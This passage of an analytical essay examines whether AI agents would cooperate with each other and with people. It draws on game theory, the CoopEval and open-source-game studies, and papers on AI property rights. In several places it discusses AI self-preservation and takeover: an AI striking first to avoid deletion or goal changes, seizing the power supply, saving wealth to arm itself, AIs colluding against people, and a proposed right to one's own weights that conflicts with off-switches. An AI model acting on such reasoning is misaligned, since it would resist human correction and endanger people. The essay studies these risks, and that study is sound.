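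The formula assumes that the gain never changes, that the partner keeps its side of the bargain, and that one refusal ends the partnership for good. It also assumes that the unit an agent keeps by refusing is worth only 1. By contrast, the more patient Blume and Ritzberger's foragers were, the more their stored food was worth to them.

d also has to include the chance that the partnership ends for some other reason. If an agent discounts the future by only 0.1 per cent a round, but its operator is 10 per cent likely to replace it each round, d is about 0.9 no matter how long the software could last.

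### What AI agents could gain from each other

Two agents can gain from trade even if neither is in need and nothing they make decays. Suppose an hour of computing lets agent A produce either 10 designs or 10 simulations, and lets agent B produce either 2 designs or 6 simulations. A is better at both, but A gives up a whole design for each simulation it makes, while B gives up only a third of one. B therefore has a *comparative advantage* in simulations. If A makes 10 designs and B makes 6 simulations, they can swap 2 designs for 4 simulations. A then has 8 designs and 4 simulations, and B has 2 of each. Alone, A could have made 8 designs and only 2 simulations, and B could have made 2 designs and no simulations.

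This gain depends on computing time being scarce and on the agents being different. If B could copy A's software, it would produce as much in an hour as A does, and neither would gain from the swap. Trade among AI agents would then depend on things that are harder to copy, such as private data, a licence or a robot in a particular place. Copying could therefore reduce trade more than saving does.

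Joint projects can benefit even a very rich agent. Suppose a project requires 30 units of resources and is worth 15 to each of three agents. None of them would build it alone, but each gains 5 if they contribute equally. If one agent were rich and the project were worth 40 to it, that agent would gain from building it alone, but equal contributions from the other two would save it 20. The other two might then refuse to contribute because they expect the rich agent to build the project anyway.

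A lasting stock also needs protection, and the more an agent has stored, the more reason it has to cooperate in protecting it. AI agents that cannot secure their stocks alone might share guards or hold backup copies of each other's data, much as acorn woodpeckers defend a granary together.

Reputation matters to any agent that wants future customers, even one that never gets hungry. But an agent that already has everything it wants doesn't need customers, and one that can come back under a new name loses little by cheating.

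Shared origin might matter more for software than for animals, because AI agents can be exact copies. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours help between identical copies whenever b is larger than c. But whether copies have an incentive to help each other depends on what they want. If two copies both want more paperclips to exist, neither minds which of them gets the steel, but if each wants the largest bank balance, they are rivals.

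Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which language models generally cooperated more when researchers told them that their partner was similar. But an arbitrary similarity score had much the same effect as one from a meaningful test, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. An agent that cooperates because it believes its partner is similar could therefore be easy to fool.

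### Reading a partner's code

Software agents can also make promises credible in ways that animals can't. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. As in the donation game, strangers who play only once should both defect.

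Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both players get 3. A player who submitted a different program would get at most 1, so neither can gain by changing programs. Such a pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. They cooperate even if d is zero, because neither player has to care about the future.

If agents cooperate only with programs identical to their own, one extra comment would end cooperation, so agents need to understand programs that differ from theirs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed language models 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they had scrambled all the names.

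In a second experiment, agents wrote and revised their own programs over ten rounds of play. The agents instructed to deceive put feints into their code but did not score much better than their opponents.

These programs were short and readable, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. An agent would also have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs.

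### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several other ways to support cooperation. It tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all older than today's best models. The models, each instructed to maximize its own points, played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to.

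In the repeated version, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In the reputation versions, players changed partners but saw each new partner's record. A mediator acted for players who delegated to it, and its moves could depend on how many did so. A contract set payments between players based on what each did. The players themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

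The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. For the third column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection | Needs future rounds in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 | Yes |
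| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not measured | Yes |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not measured | Yes |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | No |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | No |

Contracts and mediators worked best, and neither depends on patience or need. Reputation did poorly, and giving the models more information about past dealings seemed to make it worse. Tewolde suggests that long histories are hard to interpret, while the cost of each choice is clear in a contract. The study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so other designs might do better.

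The results for repeated play are consistent with the patience formula. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, cooperating gives a player 1 less in the current round than defecting would, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1 more per round than mutual defection, so G is 1. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, G × d/(1 − d) is 4, well above the 1 required. Changing that chance to 70 or 90 per cent made little difference to how much the models cooperated, as the formula predicts, since both are also high enough to support cooperation.

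Under reputation, though, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what incentives predict.

A change to this game would test how savings affect cooperation. If players had a store that raised the payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 1.8, G would fall to 0.2 and the future gains would be worth only 0.8. Repeated play should then stop supporting cooperation, while contracts and mediators could still support it. But contracts and mediators can help only when agents have something to gain from cooperating. In all these games, the players did gain from cooperating, and enforcement was free and perfect.

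In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) agree that AI systems could mediate disputes and monitor agreements. They also warn that people may adopt AI agents to gain an advantage over competitors, which could make conflicts faster and larger.

### Merging goals

Two agents might go further and hand their resources to a single successor that pursues both their goals. Neither could then cheat the other, because one agent would have replaced them both.

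Agreeing on the successor's goals could be difficult. Suppose one agent wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and they tell the successor to maximize the total number of both. If a paperclip takes less steel than a staple, the successor will make only paperclips. The agents would therefore have to agree on how to divide the steel, and the one with the larger stock could demand better terms because it has less to lose if the talks fail.

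They would also need to check that the successor will do what they agreed and that neither has held anything back. Merging is still mostly theoretical, and people have no obvious way to take part in it.

### What people can offer AI agents

The case that AI agents will cooperate with people is weaker than the case that they will cooperate with each other. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) concludes that most of the mechanisms that produced altruism in animals and people would not lead AIs to treat people well. Reciprocity, for example, lasts only while people can benefit AIs. People seldom cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them, and AIs far more capable than any person may see people the same way. Reciprocity could still develop among AIs.

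Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other. The paper states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but the conclusion still holds because people and AIs are almost unrelated in the rule's sense.

Selection between groups would also favour all-AI groups, unless people added something to a mixed group. Hendrycks considers deliberate incentives, artificial consciences and coalitions against cheats more promising.

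Vallstrom's argument and the argument about kin and groups apply only if AIs come to evolve much as living things do. The argument about reciprocity doesn't need that assumption, because it is about fallback payoffs.

### Would property rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could give AIs a reason to stay at peace with people. Today, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can delete it or change its goals. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to shut it down first. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

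They argue that a contract in which both sides promise never to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have by attacking at the start.

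Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting in this model and say that it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if each trade is worth d times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − d). That is 300 at d = 0.99, and it reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. This threshold is harder to meet when the two sides trade less often. It allows them to discount the future by about 20 per cent a year if they trade every day, but by only 0.06 per cent if they trade once a year.

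Each side also has to trust the other. In the same model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack, and a side that stays peaceful but is attacked gets nothing. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should choose peace only if it thinks people are at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If peace is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

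They also cite evidence from human societies that trade reduces conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This is weak evidence about AIs, because each group in these cases would have found it hard to give up everything the other produced.

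### When taking beats trading

Salib and Goldstein accept that peace through trade requires people to have something to sell, and they hope comparative advantage will provide it. An AI short of chips, for example, might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. But an AI short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

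*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) works out how much trade can protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. Suppose new technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that could produce 85 per cent as much without people would give up at most 15 per cent of resources to keep their help, which is enough. An AI that could produce 95 per cent as much would give up at most 5 per cent, which isn't. Whether trade can protect people in this model does not depend on patience.

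Even an AI that needs people might not pay them well. Mohseni shows that an AI with enough bargaining power will pay people only enough to keep them working, which may leave them worse off than they were before AI. If several groups can supply the same thing, competition between them also lowers the price.

People have some protection because war destroys resources. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between people and an AI destroys 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it can expect 76 per cent from war and people can expect 4 per cent. Some peaceful divisions are still better for both sides, but they give people only between 4 and 24 per cent.

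People could try to make sure that an AI would still lose a lot by going to war. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. In Mohseni's model, a threat to destroy 8 per cent of an AI's potential output could add 8 percentage points to what it would give up for peace, so the AI that offered 5 per cent would give up 13 per cent. But if the AI's potential output grew tenfold and the damage stayed the same, the threat would add less than 1 point.

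An AI with property rights could also use durable wealth to prepare an attack, saving its earnings and spending them on weapons, political influence or improvements to itself until it had nothing to fear from people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, including disclosure to regulators and bans on such spending. Mohseni replies that laws need an enforcer. Once people have lost their power over AIs, that enforcer will be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself, so people's safety will depend on what AIs are designed to value.

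In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports similar rights but concedes that the idea appears risky. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI that always wants more could outbid people for land and energy without starting a war.

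Another worry is that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that the law already limits rights through fair procedures and would allow an off-switch. An off-switch may be harder to reconcile with *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes giving AIs an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist.

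*The case for AI property rights* gives a reason for peace that holds even if people have nothing to sell. AIs that own property would hesitate to take people's property, because anyone willing to ignore property law might take theirs next. The more an AI owns, the stronger this reason becomes. But it fails if AIs can agree to protect only each other's property. Such an agreement is easier if they can read each other's code and make binding contracts, so the tools that help AIs cooperate with each other could make people less safe.
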